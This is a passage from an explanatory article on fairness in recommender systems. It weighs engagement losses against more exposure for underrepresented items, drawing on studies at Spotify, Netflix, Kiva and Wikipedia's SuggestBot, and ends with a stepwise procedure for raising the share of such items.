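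An operator who wants to help moderately popular creators may be able to do so without reducing engagement, at least for a while. The experiment is less encouraging for anyone who wants to promote the most obscure items, because that requires predictions that don't rely on past use. SuggestBot can already make such predictions, since its text comparison can score an article that nobody has edited for years.

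People finished more titles, but the shares of plays that lasted at least 30 minutes and that earned a thumbs up both fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix during the study, think the extra titles were ones that people would not otherwise have bothered to start.

If a platform introduces a fairness rule while its predictions are improving, total engagement can rise even if the rule itself reduces it. The rule's effect is the difference in engagement between the improved recommender with the rule and the same recommender without it.

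### Variety for one person and for the whole audience

Personalising recommendations can spread attention across more items while narrowing what each person gets. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues studied 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast on the app. For two weeks in spring 2019, everyone saw a row of ten recommended podcasts. One group saw the most popular podcasts among people of the same age, gender and country. A model chose podcasts for each person in the other group, based mostly on the music they listened to.

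The personalised group played 28.9% more podcasts per person. But among those who played any, the variety of categories each person heard was 11.5% lower, measured by Shannon entropy. Differences between listeners grew by 6.0%.

Personalising also brought in 36% more listeners, and if the newcomers had narrower tastes, they could explain part of the 11.5% fall. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened either way, and found nearly the same fall, 11.3%.

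A small example shows how the two kinds of variety can move in opposite directions. Suppose there are four listeners and four podcasts.

| What people play | Podcasts per person | Podcasts with an audience |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone plays A and B | 2 | 2 |
| Each person plays a different one of A, B, C and D | 1 | 4 |

Compared with the first row, the second helps the makers of C and D but gives each listener less variety.

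At Netflix, both kinds of variety increased. Netflix's comparison group already had personal recommendations, while Spotify's had a list of general hits, which probably covered more subjects than any one person's taste.

An operator therefore has to decide whether it wants more work on women's biographies across Wikipedia or wants every editor to come across some. It can increase the total work with the least loss of engagement by recommending the biographies to the editors most likely to work on them, though the World Cup editor's list could then stay entirely male. To show some to every editor, the software also has to add them where the score gap is wide, which will reduce engagement more.

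### Adapting to what each person tolerates

Another way to reduce the loss is to vary a person's recommendations only in ways that person already seems to accept. *Opportunistic Multi-aspect Fairness through Personalized Re-ranking* (Sonboli, Eskandanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a woman who makes small loans to entrepreneurs abroad. Her three past loans all went to women in Africa, but for different sectors, namely agriculture, health and clothing. She might ignore a man in Asia who keeps livestock, yet lend to an African woman working in education, a sector that gets too little money.

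The algorithm measures a person's tolerance for each feature as the Shannon entropy of their past choices. The lender's tolerance is zero for region and gender, and log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, for sector.

The software then builds the list one item at a time, choosing whichever has the highest

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the items already chosen

Similarity depends mostly on features where the person's tolerance is high. A second loan to an African woman therefore carries no penalty, but a second agricultural loan does. Feature values the operator wants to promote, such as education, also get extra weight, so a loan from an underfunded sector missing from the list counts as especially different from the rest.

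In offline tests on data from Kiva, a non-profit lending site, combining the extra weights with the measure of tolerance gave underrepresented countries and sectors 22.8% of places in the recommendation lists, with a 3% loss of accuracy. The weights alone gave them 17.0%. The tolerance measure alone gave them only 12.7%, presumably because a list can be varied without including anything underrepresented.

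An earlier version, in Liu and Burke's *Personalizing Fairness-aware Re-ranking* (2018), did less well. It gave each person a single tolerance score and multiplied the fairness bonus by it. At a 5% loss of accuracy, a uniform bonus covered more providers than the personalized one in all eight tests on film data. But Liu and Burke had randomly assigned the films to invented providers, so the range of providers a viewer watched had nothing to do with taste. On Kiva's data, where the providers were real regions, the two methods performed almost equally well.

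The more serious problem is that the score measures how varied an editor's history is, which can differ from how tolerant he is. In the earlier example, one editor worked on nine biographies of men and one of a woman only because he came across so few about women. His gender tolerance is 0.47 bits out of a possible 1. The World Cup editor's score from that evening is zero, and it will stay there if the software never shows him a woman's biography.

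Short histories make this worse. If the lender had picked her three borrowers without regard to gender, from a site where half were women, there would still be a one in four chance that all three were the same gender.

Other kinds of data have similar gaps. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of news recommenders, found that readers' stated preferences captured their broad interests better than they captured the range of what they read. It also found that the logged recommendations accounted for only a modest share of clicks. The audit advises platforms not to treat clicks alone as preferences.

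An operator could show everyone a small minimum of underrepresented items and add more for people who respond. This would work on a video app, where someone may see hundreds of items a day, but it would hardly work on SuggestBot. If an editor gets ten women's biographies over several lists and has the usual 1.5% chance of editing each, there is an 86% chance that he edits none. The software would therefore have to learn from groups of similar editors.

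Adapting recommendations to each person may also do nothing to increase the total exposure of underrepresented content. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pushes a model towards popular or little-known items according to each person's history. In offline tests on four datasets, it brought recommendations 4% to 16% closer to people's past tastes, but the overall popularity of the recommended items barely changed. Some people got more obscure items and others got more hits. An operator with a target for the whole service still has to enforce it separately, and can use each person's tolerance to decide who gets the added items. Pinterest's results suggest that this targeting is worthwhile, since its gains came from people who had already shown an interest in varied skin tones.

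### What people notice

Part of the expected loss in engagement depends on people noticing a change and disliking it. In *User Perception of Fairness-Calibrated Recommendations*, Alves, Jannach and colleagues (2024) tested this with 500 people, most of them recruited through a Brazilian book-review site. Each participant rated some films, received a list of ten and picked one to watch later. For four of the six groups, the researchers had replaced about two of the ten films so that the list better matched the films the person had rated, in popularity for two groups and in production budget for the other two.

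The added films made up about 21% of those lists and 20% of the choices. Across all four groups combined, an added film was roughly 8% less likely to be chosen than the other films, but the 95% interval runs from about 32% less likely to 18% more likely. Participants did not rate the changed lists as worse. In the popularity groups, 26 of the 33 added films that people chose were little known. In the budget groups, only 6 of the 32 added films that people chose were low-budget, so those groups provide little evidence about how people respond to low-budget films.

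But everyone had to pick a film, so the study couldn't detect people losing interest in the whole list. It also depended on changing the recommendations by the right amount. In a pilot with 365 people, the same design replaced fewer than one film in ten, and the groups hardly differed.

One group received an unchanged list with a note that it might include lesser-known and lower-budget films. This group rated the fairness of the recommendations at 6.1 out of 7, compared with 5.5 in the group without the note. A platform could therefore seem fairer without changing its recommendations, so it should publish the measured shares along with any such note.

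Ungruh, Dinnissen and colleagues (2024) tested a much larger change in *Putting Popularity Bias Mitigation to the Test*. They gave 40 Spotify users three lists of 25 songs and asked them to pick five from each. On one list, 81% of the songs were little known. People recognised fewer songs on that list, but their satisfaction did not differ significantly between the lists. Unfamiliar songs seemed less well chosen in one respect, but they also gave people a sense of discovering music, which raised satisfaction.

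This evidence is encouraging but limited. The study had only 40 participants, so it could have missed a sizeable drop, and none of them had mainstream tastes. They were also asked to explore new music. Someone who wants familiar songs while cooking, or an editor with ten minutes to spare, may react differently.

### Settings that people can see

A visible setting avoids some of the guesswork about how much variety people will tolerate, because they can state it directly. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* describes a 2023 field experiment that added a row of "Broad Recommendations" to a film site. One version had a slider with five levels of variety. In interviews before the experiment, most users wanted films that suited their tastes, but some preferred a narrow selection and others a broader one, so no single hidden level would have suited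 both groups.

A setting also lets annoyed users adjust their recommendations instead of leaving, but it has little overall effect if few people use it. Suppose women are the subjects of 23% of recommended biographies, and 10% of editors switch on an option that raises the share in their own recommendations to 50%. The overall share rises only to 25.7%. An operator with a target for the whole service will probably need to make a moderate change the default, explain it, and let people turn it up or down. A user's choice to turn it down will also be better evidence that they won't tolerate the change than their edit history is.

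### Raising the share in steps

Nobody can predict the loss precisely, so it makes sense to raise the share of underrepresented content gradually. The steps below combine the methods from the experiments.

1. Choose the target, the largest acceptable loss and the dates for checking results. Set aside a random comparison group that gets every other update to the software but not the fairness rule.
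2. Begin with the underrepresented items that have the smallest score gap, and include some people whose histories show no interest in them.
3. Have the software mark each item that the previous step would not have shown, and measure the response to those items separately.
4. Compare total engagement and return visits with the comparison group. Look at new and occasional users separately, because *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) found large differences in how much novelty people tolerate, which averages conceal.
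5. Let the recommender learn from the new responses before calculating the score gaps for the next step.
6. Stop when the newly added items do worse than the limit allows, when the total loss is too large, or when a further increase brings no more use of underrepresented content. Then return to the last step that passed.

The third step matters because an average can hide a bad increase. Suppose SuggestBot adds women's biographies to each list three at a time, and the articles they replace have 2.0% uptake. If the operator accepts uptake up to 20% lower, as in the earlier SuggestBot margin calculation, the limit is 1.6%.

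| Women's biographies added | Uptake of the newest three | Average uptake of all added |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9% | 1.90% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 1.85% |
| 9 | 1.2% | 1.63% |

With nine biographies, the average is still above the limit, but the last three are well below it. Adding those three loses two successes for every three successes it brings in, so the operator should go back to six.

Gains also tend to level off. On Taobao, raising the number of saved videos per request from 200 to 1,000 increased the gain in new categories from 2.69% to 3.47%, but doubling the number to 2,000 added only 0.18 points.

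Returning to the previous level of steering is probably safe if the operator does it early. Most of the effects on Spotify listeners faded soon after the podcast experiment ended. For the same reason, a short campaign for underrepresented content may have little lasting effect.

Small services can't take many steps. SuggestBot made about 10,000 recommendations a month during its experiment, so changing three places in 30 would produce about 1,000 newly added articles a month. Detecting a 20% fall in their uptake would require about 26,000 of them, so testing a single step would take roughly two years. A project of that size would do better to make one larger change, keep a comparison group, and decide from the expected loss without waiting for a statistically significant result.
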